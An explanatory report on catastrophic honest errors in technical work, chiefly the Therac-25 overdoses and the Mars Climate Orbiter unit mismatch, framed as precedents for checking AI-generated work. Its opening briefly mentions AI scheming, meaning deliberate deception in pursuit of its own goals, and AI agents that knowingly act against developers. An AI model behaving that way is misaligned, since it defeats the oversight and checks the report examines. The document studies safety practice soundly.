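# Catastrophes caused by honest errors in unverified technical work as precedents for AI

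## Honest errors and the checks meant to catch them

An honest error is a mistake in technical work, such as a computer program, an engineering calculation, a statistical analysis or a safety assessment, made without intent to deceive or harm. Most such mistakes can be fixed in an afternoon, but a few have been catastrophic. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, partly because of faults in its software. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of a mix-up in units of measurement. In both cases the faulty work had passed the checks meant to catch errors. AI systems now produce code, analysis and research in large volume, so these failures may be relevant to AI-generated work, meaning work that an AI system produces wholly or largely by itself.

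The question is pressing because of the claim that AI could cause a disaster through plausible but bad work, and not only through scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives people to pursue its own goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over AI safety research, people could come to believe that a dangerous new system is safe, even though no agent tried to sabotage anything.

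In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or from AI systems that knowingly act against their developers. They reason that testing and other standard safety engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. Past accidents are evidence of how well those practices work.

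### Error, negligence, concealment and fraud

In American health research, the definition of misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and explicitly excludes honest error and differences of opinion, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025). The office had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", but dropped the definition after public comments, according to Mondaq's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule With Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*. Universities therefore have to infer honesty from the circumstances. The guidance suggests that they ask whether the mistake happened once or is part of a pattern, whether a competent researcher could plausibly have made it, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct it, and whether most of the errors moved the data towards the hypothesis.

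That last test is useful but not decisive. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, but a researcher who rechecks only the disappointing results will leave errors in the favorable ones without ever intending to deceive.

Fraud is the clearest departure from honest error, because the person knew the work was false and meant others to rely on it. Negligence involves no such intent, but the person or firm took less care than a competent practitioner would have. Concealment begins when someone learns of a mistake, or of the harm it did, and keeps others from finding out. The original mistake may have been entirely honest.

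Real cases can mix honest error with less excusable conduct. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the history of the radiation machine from lawsuits and government files. Nothing in their account suggests that the programmer meant any harm. It is harder to excuse the safety analysis by the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which apparently left out the software. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. By then, a clinic in Ontario had notified the company of an overdose and a patient in Georgia had sued it. It is difficult to tell whether AECL was lying or had persuaded itself that its claims were true, because Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about the company's management.

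The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. People who expect punishment for such lapses stop reporting them, so blaming them too quickly deprives the organisation of warnings. Reason recommends a "just culture", in which everyone understands where the line between blameless and blameworthy acts lies, and blameworthy acts are not excused.

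The word "honest" needs care when applied to an AI system. Shah and colleagues define an AI mistake as a case in which the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer never intended. But they define knowing so broadly that a model with an "instinctive" bias picked up in training can count as acting knowingly. People would usually consider a human engineer's error honest if it came from an ingrained bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" for unintentional failures by developers who follow reasonable safety practices, but its list of causes includes inadequate testing, which might well be negligence in a human firm.

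### Latent errors, verification and validation

Many of the worst errors are latent, meaning that they are present in a system but do no harm until particular conditions arise. Reason compares such weaknesses to pathogens in a body, which may lie dormant for years before they combine with a local trigger. His category is wider than error, since it also includes decisions about staffing, schedules or equipment that may have been sensible when managers made them.

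Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20, an older machine in the same family, contained the same software mistake that investigators later implicated in patient deaths on the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state whatever its software does. Nobody was injured on the Therac-20, and nobody recognised the mistake until after the accidents on the newer machine. The Therac-20's clean safety record was therefore very weak evidence about the quality of its code.

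Reason points out that people can find and remove latent weaknesses, unlike slips of the moment, before they cause harm. Engineers divide that search into two tasks. Verification checks that work meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification itself serves the real need. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification is tied to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to whether the product does its intended job in its intended environment. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, repeated in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

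Suppose a family orders a wardrobe 240 centimetres tall and 60 deep for a bedroom with a ceiling at 245. The joiner builds it to the millimetre, so it passes any check against the drawing. The family assembles it flat on the bedroom floor, but it jams against the ceiling when they tilt it upright, because its diagonal is a little over 247 centimetres. The wardrobe passed verification but failed validation, and measuring it more carefully against the drawing would not have revealed the problem.

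In computing, flawed requirements seem to cause more failures than code that doesn't meet its requirements. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most earlier computer-related accidents had come from the requirements, for instance from an omitted condition in the environment. The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, is also an exception. Its specification called for metric units and the software did not comply, so checking the software against the specification could have caught the error.

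A component also needs to be validated again when engineers move it into a new system, because its intended environment changes. NASA tells its engineers not to rely on the checks that a reused product passed in its original application. Leveson and Turner likewise argue that the safety of reused software is a property of the system it runs in, not of the software alone.

### What each kind of check can see

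People who do technical work are usually the first to test it. They know the work best and can test it quickly, but they tend to try the cases they had in mind while making it, which are the most likely to come out right. Reports of testing can also be misleading. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When the users pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

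In a review, someone other than the author examines the work before anyone relies on it. In science this is mostly peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it. They can spot a weak argument, a missing comparison or a claim that conflicts with the rest of the field. But they usually work from the finished text, so they cannot see a wrong cell range in a spreadsheet the author never sent. Engineering reviewers may have full access and still miss errors if they lack the right background. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study of the Mars failure, concludes that independent reviews should have caught the unit mismatch before launch, and advises managers to make sure review teams have the skills the job requires.

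Independent recalculation exposes slips that no reader would notice. Someone else works out the answer again, preferably with other code and another method, and compares the two results. An error in the input data will still go undetected if both calculations start from the same data. Repeating the work with the same code and method is a weaker check. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide the errors of AI models into bias, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its answers differ between attempts. A second run will tend to expose variance but repeat errors caused by bias. In their experiments on models released in 2025, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer, which gives repetition some value as a check on AI-generated work. They expect some failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more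 than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

An end-to-end test runs the whole chain, from realistic input to final output. It is especially useful for finding errors in the connections between parts built by different teams, where each part may be correct by its own standards. The Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error was in a data file that passed from one team's software to another's. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found no sign that anyone had completed an end-to-end test of that software. These tests are expensive, and they cover only the conditions that the testers think to set up.

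Unlike most other checkers, regulators can keep a product off the market. But they seldom have the staff to redo the maker's work, so their approval depends heavily on what the maker submits. In 1986, after the Therac-25 had already overdosed several patients, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration complained of an apparent lack of documents on its software specifications and test plan. Leveson and Turner also worry that a company that meets the official standard may feel it has done its duty and look no further. They quote a proposal by J.A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute for a panel that would analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator independently of its manufacturer.

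Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. It can reveal that a finding came from chance or from the peculiarities of one sample, which rereading the original study cannot do. But replication happens late, often after other people have built on the finding, and a team that uses the same faulty measurement method will repeat the error.

A barrier is a device or procedure that prevents harm from errors without looking for them, such as the interlocks on the Therac-20 or a valve that opens when pressure climbs too high. It works even when nobody understands the error, but a good barrier can also hide the error. AECL chose not to duplicate all the earlier hardware protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety.

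Calling any of these checks "independent" requires evidence that it does not share the data, assumptions or methods of the work it tests. Checks that do share them can all fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Adding more checks of the same kind then improves safety much less than it appears to.

### Layers with holes, and normal accidents

Reason's Swiss cheese model has become the standard picture of how checks and barriers work together. It represents the defences of a hazardous system as slices of cheese standing one behind another. The slices are engineered devices, people and procedures, and each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

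The holes in the defences have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and can leave a hole open for years. Reason argues that nearly all accidents combine the two, so he asks investigators to focus much more on how and why the defences failed than on who blundered. NASA took the same view within a week of losing its spacecraft. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), Edward Weiler, then head of NASA's space science programme, said "The problem here was not the error". He blamed the agency's systems engineering and the checks that had failed to detect the error.

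*Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement for Reason's Swiss cheese model, notes that critics have found the model too simple and too static. The second criticism is a little unfair to Reason's own text, which describes the holes as moving, but it fits the diagram that most people remember. A more serious limitation for this report is that the picture does not explain why holes line up. Readers can easily conclude that this is bad luck, when a shared assumption may have made the same hole in every slice.

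The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), was less hopeful about adding safeguards. He sorted systems along two dimensions. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to work out what is happening. Where both conditions hold, Perrow argued, some accidents are unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, retells an example of an aircraft accident traced to a coffee maker. A fire reignited twice during the descent, the crew could not dump fuel or use the landing flaps, the brakes failed, and the aircraft overran the runway.

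If Perrow is right, extra safeguards may make matters worse, since each one adds parts and interactions. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. But the record of what Reason calls high reliability organisations is evidence against this view. These include nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which run complex operations under time pressure. Those that researchers studied had gone years with almost no catastrophic failures. Reason credits a constant preoccupation with failure, in which staff expect errors, rehearse for them and treat each one as a sign of a wider problem. Perrow accepted that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. So his argument is best read as a warning about particular designs, and it does not excuse an organisation that skipped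 an obvious test. The Mars error built up over a nine-month flight, so somebody had months to find it.

### Five documented failures

Five episodes are especially useful for studying how such errors get through. In each, the work passed the checks in place at the time, and investigators or critics later explained publicly what had gone wrong. The Therac-25 case involved control software, and the Mars Climate Orbiter case involved data passed between two teams. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made a spreadsheet error in an influential 2010 study of government debt and growth. Boeing's MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, changed during development after engineers had assessed its hazards. The replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, concerns the habits of whole research fields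 more than any single mistake.

A collection of failures like this one can show how checks fail but not how often, because the errors that checks catch are seldom recorded. The collection is also weighted towards public agencies, regulated products and published science. Leveson and Turner observed that fear of liability and lost business usually keeps the details of serious engineering mistakes private, and that government regulation is one of the few things that makes them public.

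The harm differs greatly from case to case. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Therac-25 gave six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed some patients and seriously injured others. The Mars failure meant the loss of a spacecraft and its science, but nobody was hurt. Reinhart and Rogoff's study may have strengthened the case for cutting public spending, but economists dispute how much it influenced governments. The replication crisis left scientists with a literature they could not fully trust, and the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to measure. None of the five comes close to what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm, an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity.

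## Therac-25 and the software left out of its safety analysis

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to make a beam that can destroy tumours. Electrons reach only fairly shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine fired them at a target to produce X-rays. A hospital therefore needed only one machine for both treatments. AECL released the computer-controlled version in late 1982 and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

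### One beam, two treatments

In electron mode, the Therac-25 used scanning magnets to spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evened out the beam, but it absorbed so much radiation that the machine needed an electron current some 100 times stronger than in electron mode. If the machine fired that current while the target and filter were out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose.

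Both sets of equipment sat on a turntable that rotated the correct set into the beam's path. A third position, called "field light", held a mirror that let the operator use ordinary light to see where the beam would fall. That position had no dose detector because nobody expected a beam there.

AECL and the French company CGR had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to older CGR machines that had already treated patients without one. They kept the existing hardware protection. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe states. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Its software both moved the turntable and checked its position, so a software fault could put the wrong equipment in the beam and also disable the check.

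According to Leveson and Turner, one programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years. It ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables. Nothing stopped one task from changing a variable while another was still relying on the old value. Programs built this way are prone to race conditions, in which the result depends on which task finishes first.

### Three overdoses explained away

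The first known overdose happened on 3 June 1985 at the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman having follow-up treatment for breast cancer felt a "tremendous force of heat". She told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was impossible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. The patient lost her breast and the use of her shoulder and arm.

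When Still asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers replied three days later that it could not. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the injury before March 1986, although it said Still had asked some "rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner think some AECL administrators must have known about the injury by November 1985, when the patient's lawsuit was under way, but the company did not investigate then.

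The second overdose came seven weeks after the first, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds, and the display showed "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator could resume after this kind of pause by pressing P, for "proceed", and did so four times. Each time the machine stopped again and showed no dose. An AECL technician later put the actual dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. The patient, who was 40, died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, if she had lived she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

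This time AECL investigated. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. They found that a single faulty signal could make the computer misread that position, and they redesigned the system to tolerate such a fault. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed "an improvement over the old system by at least five orders of magnitude", meaning that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. But in its final report to the FDA, the company conceded that it could only suspect the cause. In its August letter to American users, AECL asked them to check the equipment's position by eye but did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

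A consultant hired by the clinic recommended fitting a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to do the same and to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing P. AECL installed no independent device at that stage, and it reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

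In December 1985 a woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff suspected the slotted trays that shape the beam, but somebody had already thrown them away. They also X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the damage, and wrongly denied any earlier incidents. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had claimed that an earlier repair, made for a fault it never confirmed, improved safety by "five orders of magnitude". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The patient needed skin grafts but survived with a minor disability.

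### The fault in data entry

The next two accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, which had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator was preparing a man for an electron treatment of 180 rads to his upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved back up and changed it to "e". The rest of the prescription was correct, so she pressed return until the cursor reached the bottom of the screen. The display showed "beam ready".

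When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested, so she pressed P to proceed. The patient had just felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second attempt caused what felt like a shock in his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor and audio link were not working that day. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. The man lost the use of his left arm, both legs and his voice, and died five months later.

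Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff also said they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested that an electrical fault might be to blame, but an independent engineering firm brought in by the hospital found none. The machine went back into service on 7 April.

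Four days later the same operator made the same correction to the prescription for a man with skin cancer on his face. She heard a loud noise over the intercom, which now worked, and then the patient moaning for help. He said he had felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died on 1 May, and the autopsy found acute radiation injury to his brain.

Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After a great deal of effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54. The fault appeared only when the operator edited the prescription quickly, as someone who had done it many times naturally would. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster. AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine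 and measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the field.

The cause was a race condition. One task in the program stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-part variable. A second task read one part and set the strength of the beam, and a third read the other part and moved the turntable. Nothing checked that the beam and the turntable agreed.

The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and the programmer had allowed for edits during that time. A routine checked for edits whenever a particular flag was set. But the routine cleared the flag after handling the first magnet, so the program ignored any edits made while it was setting the rest.

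| Time | Operator | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Enters "x" and moves to the bottom of the screen | Loads the X-ray beam settings, marks data entry as complete and starts on the magnets |
| After the first magnet | Still at the keyboard | Stops looking for edits |
| Before about 8 seconds | Goes back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom | Moves the turntable to the electron position, but keeps the X-ray beam settings |
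| About 8 seconds | Sees "beam ready" | Finds data entry complete and moves on to the next phase |
| Treatment | Presses B for "beam on" | Fires the strong X-ray current with no target in its path |

The fault would have stayed hidden with a slower operator, who would either have made the correction after the magnets were set or not have reached the bottom of the screen by then.

Separately, the concentrated beam saturated the detectors that measured the dose, so the display showed a reading far below the true dose. An operator who saw "6 units" had good reason to think the patient needed more radiation.

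On 15 April AECL wrote to users, telling them as a temporary solution to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and hold its switch contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and gave no reason for disabling the key. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan. In September, while that plan was still under discussion, AECL told the agency that its proposed changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those in Tyler.

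### The check that the program skipped

The sixth overdose happened before AECL had installed those changes. On 17 January 1987 a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total, including two small film exposures. The operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment and gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into the treatment position. The beam came on while the mirror was still in its path. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed P. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He developed burns in the same striped pattern that had puzzled hospital staff a year earlier.

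AECL's engineers spent a week on the hardware before they looked at the software and found a second fault, unrelated to the one in Tyler. While the operator completed the setup, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero meant that the program still had to check the turntable. But Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero. In simplified form:

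```
Set-Up Test, repeated until the machine is ready:
    add 1 to Class3              (255 + 1 becomes 0)
    if no fault is on record:
        go on to treatment

Housekeeper, running alongside:
    if Class3 is not 0:
        check the turntable and record any fault
    if Class3 is 0:
        skip the check
```

If the operator gave the "set" command when Class3 was zero, the program recorded no fault and turned on the full beam. AECL corrected this by assigning Class3 a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

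The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose. Fleischman counts three deaths from the six accidents, presumably this man and the two in Tyler. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, which would mean AECL had replaced the wrong part. Leveson and Turner also consider a software error likely in Hamilton, but say nobody can now determine which one.

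### How the faults got through

AECL had analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a method in which engineers start from a hazard, work back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and estimate the probability of each event. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer failures to faulty components and random disturbances, such as stray particles. On that basis, it estimated the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion and of "computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion. The report gave no justification for either number. In Tyler, one machine fired with the beam settings of the wrong mode twice in three weeks.

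The claim about the Hamilton repair may have come from a similar calculation. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL combined the probability of a microswitch failing, typically about one in 100,000, with the failure rates of the other safeguards. Such a calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and it leaves out software faults that bypass the microswitches completely.

Past use also made the software look safer than it was. AECL's programmer had built on the Therac-6 code and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatment. The company's quality assurance manager apparently learned of the borrowed routines only after the accidents. The new machine then built up a good record of its own. Saturday Night's *FATAL DOSE* (1994) reports that the accelerator in Marietta had given 20,000 irradiations when it burned the first patient. In *Medical Devices* (1995), an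 appendix to her textbook on system safety, Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. A program that fails once in tens of thousands of treatments is very reliable by ordinary standards, but it is still unsafe if that one failure can kill.

The FDA also relied on earlier products. It let manufacturers sell an accelerator once they had shown that it was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market, and it required nothing more for the Therac-25.

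Testing was unlikely to reveal either fault. AECL did a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. Both faults appeared only when an operator acted within a narrow window of time. AECL's own engineer, who knew which error he was looking for, missed it because he typed too slowly. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson calls the design untestable, meaning that standard methods would most likely have missed the known errors. She recommends simpler designs and testing each software module by itself.

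The machine stopped so often that operators learned not to raise the alarm. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Malfunction 54 meant that the dose was either too high or too low, and AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The operator in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), which draws on a medical physicist's recollections, also blames the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. The Canadian regulator had asked for roughly that change four months before the first overdose in Tyler.

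Some warnings reached AECL. Its quality control manager testified that two clinics had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode in early 1985, and that another report followed in the summer. Both times the company believed it had fixed the software. Nobody can tell whether these problems were related to the fault in Tyler. The hospitals had little chance of seeing a pattern, because the law did not require them to report injuries to the FDA or the manufacturer, and they learned of one another's accidents mostly through personal contacts. A government study later found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

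### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the second accident in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, tested whether the older Therac-20 had the same problem. At first he could not reproduce it. But his centre trained students on its Therac-20, and he had noticed that whenever a new class arrived, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Then it would not happen again for months. Borger worked out that beginners made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error that had injured the patients in Tyler.

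On the Therac-20 the error was a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. It had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired the machine, but this looked like an electrical problem. If AECL had asked why the old interlocks were tripping before it left them off the new machine, it might have found the fault without hurting anyone. An interlock that never trips may well be redundant, but if one trips regularly, the manufacturer should find out what it is protecting against before removing it.

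### "There will always be another bug"

After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not guarantee the machine's safety. In February 1987 it told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use of the Therac-25, and it insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. The final plan, AECL's fifth revision, included a potentiometer like the one the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. It also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing. Users had pressed hard for such changes, and a clinic in Vancouver had already built an extra interlock, which AECL's representative called redundant.

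An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data seemed to show that the correction for the Tyler fault did not work. A technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and nobody at AECL had caught the mistake before the company sent the results to the FDA.

Leveson and Turner object to accounts that blame the accidents only on a software error. They argue that complex software will always behave unexpectedly under some conditions, so correcting each fault as it is found cannot make a dangerous machine safe. The sequence of events supports them. AECL changed the microswitches after the Hamilton accident, but patients then received overdoses in Yakima and Tyler. It disabled a key after Tyler, but a different fault caused another overdose in Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the hardware changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this last accident if the company had installed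 them in time. AECL had planned those changes before anyone knew about the Class3 fault that caused it. Unlike corrections to known bugs, such hardware changes can therefore protect patients from errors that nobody has found yet.

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers had learned too little from them. Similar radiation overdoses were still happening. Companies were still replacing hardware backups with software in aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and assuming that reused software was safer because it had already been used extensively. Most standards for safety-critical software still focused on whether the code met its requirements rather than whether those requirements were safe.

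She criticizes numerical risk assessments most harshly. She writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used such an assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. But her examples come only from systems that failed. Plenty of systems that never had an accident presumably had risk assessments too, so her experience cannot show how often such assessments are misleading.

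She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities. AECL's "five orders of magnitude" would not have counted as evidence under that rule. Before the Navy set up the programme in 1963, it lost a submarine every three years on average. By 2017, it had lost none of the submarines in the programme. The ban on probabilities was surely not the only reason, since the Navy changed much else about how it built and checked its submarines, but the record makes it hard to argue that engineers need such numbers to make safe decisions.

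## The Mars Climate Orbiter and the untested data file

The error that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter was present in every thruster-firing record its navigators used, unlike the faults in the Therac-25, which appeared only when an operator pressed a key at the wrong moment. The navigators noticed something was wrong five months before the spacecraft reached Mars.

NASA launched the orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land a year later. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built both craft and operated them in flight. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the project and did the navigation, using data from Lockheed Martin.

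### From thruster to trajectory

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn a craft one way by spinning the other way. Sunlight pressing on the solar panel slowly twisted the craft, so the wheels had to spin faster and faster to resist. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired to hold the craft steady while the wheels slowed down. Each firing nudged the craft off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong the firing had been.

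After a thruster firing, the craft sent data to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") processed them and wrote the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) to a file. JPL's navigation software used this file to calculate the trajectory. The interface specification, which set the format and units for data passed between the two programs, required newton-seconds, but NASA's investigation board found that SM_FORCES had written pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor.

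Suppose the thrusters delivered 10 pound-force seconds. Dividing the impulse by the craft's mass, 629 kilograms at launch, gives the change in velocity.

| | Impulse | Change in velocity |
|---|---|---|
| What the thrusters did | 10 lbf·s, or 44.5 N·s | 44.5 ÷ 629 = 0.071 m/s |
| What the navigation software calculated | 10 N·s | 10 ÷ 629 = 0.016 m/s |

The difference is only 0.055 metres per second, but a craft with that much unrecorded sideways speed would be nearly 5 kilometres from its predicted position after a day. The file would also have looked normal to anyone who didn't already know roughly how strong the firing should have been.

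The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators were used to the Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter whose symmetrical solar panels largely cancelled out the twisting effects of sunlight. The new orbiter had a single panel on one side. Its engineers had originally planned to flip the craft over once a day so that the twists would cancel over time, but they later decided that this "barbecue" mode was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The errors in the file built up over the nine-month flight because it understated every push from the thrusters. If the errors had been random, many of them would have cancelled out.

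The board's first report does not explain how the wrong unit got into the program. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, relate the developers' account and find it surprising that the board left it out. The developers had adapted software from the Global Surveyor, which converted pounds to newtons correctly, but the conversion factor was buried in an equation, without a comment that the new team recognised. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers put in a new equation and lost the conversion without noticing. This fits what Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, told the Los Angeles Times a week after the loss: data exchanges for the Global Surveyor had always been metric. If the developers are right, the mistake came from a change to sound code, whereas on the Therac-25 reuse had carried an old mistake into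 a new machine.

### What the tracking could not see

Besides using the file, the navigators tracked the craft by radio, relying on the Doppler effect, in which a signal's frequency shifts when its source moves towards or away from the receiver. This measures motion only along the line of sight from Earth, and the thrusters pushed the orbiter mostly at right angles to that line. If a push was 80 degrees from the line of sight, for instance, less than a fifth of the missing 0.055 metres per second would have shown up in the Doppler data. Most of the thrust was also at right angles to the direction of flight, so the hidden error shifted the craft's path sideways, closer to Mars.

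The small visible part of the error puzzled the navigators. They spent extra time analysing it but knew too little about how the craft controlled its orientation to see what it meant. In its second report, published in March (NASA, 2000), the board criticised relying entirely on Earth-based tracking of a single craft, because small disturbances could build up unobserved over a long flight. The plans for the Polar Lander included other methods, such as tracking it at nearly the same time as a craft already orbiting Mars, but these were not in use when the Climate Orbiter arrived.

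### Warnings from April to September

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the thruster files because they had format errors and incorrect data on the craft's orientation. Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators whenever the thrusters fired, and they estimated the effect themselves. Wrong units are harder to notice than format errors, because a file with the wrong units loads normally, while format errors tend to stop a program from reading the file.

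The navigators began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week, it was apparent that the files underestimated the effect of the firings. Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the project kept relying on the supposedly repaired software without extra manual checks or an alternative calculation. Software that has just needed four months of repairs should probably be checked more than usual, because whatever let the first errors through may have let others through too.

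JPL had a formal procedure for reporting problems, called "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly", which was meant to track each problem until somebody resolved it. The navigators instead used email, which can tell colleagues about a problem without making any of them responsible for solving it. According to NASA's board, some members of the project did not understand the purpose of the formal procedure. The navigators also failed to convey their concerns to the spacecraft's operators or the project's managers. In its second report, the board called this lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems the "heart" of the navigation failure. It blamed the project's leaders for not giving staff the authority and responsibility to press their concerns until someone dealt with them.

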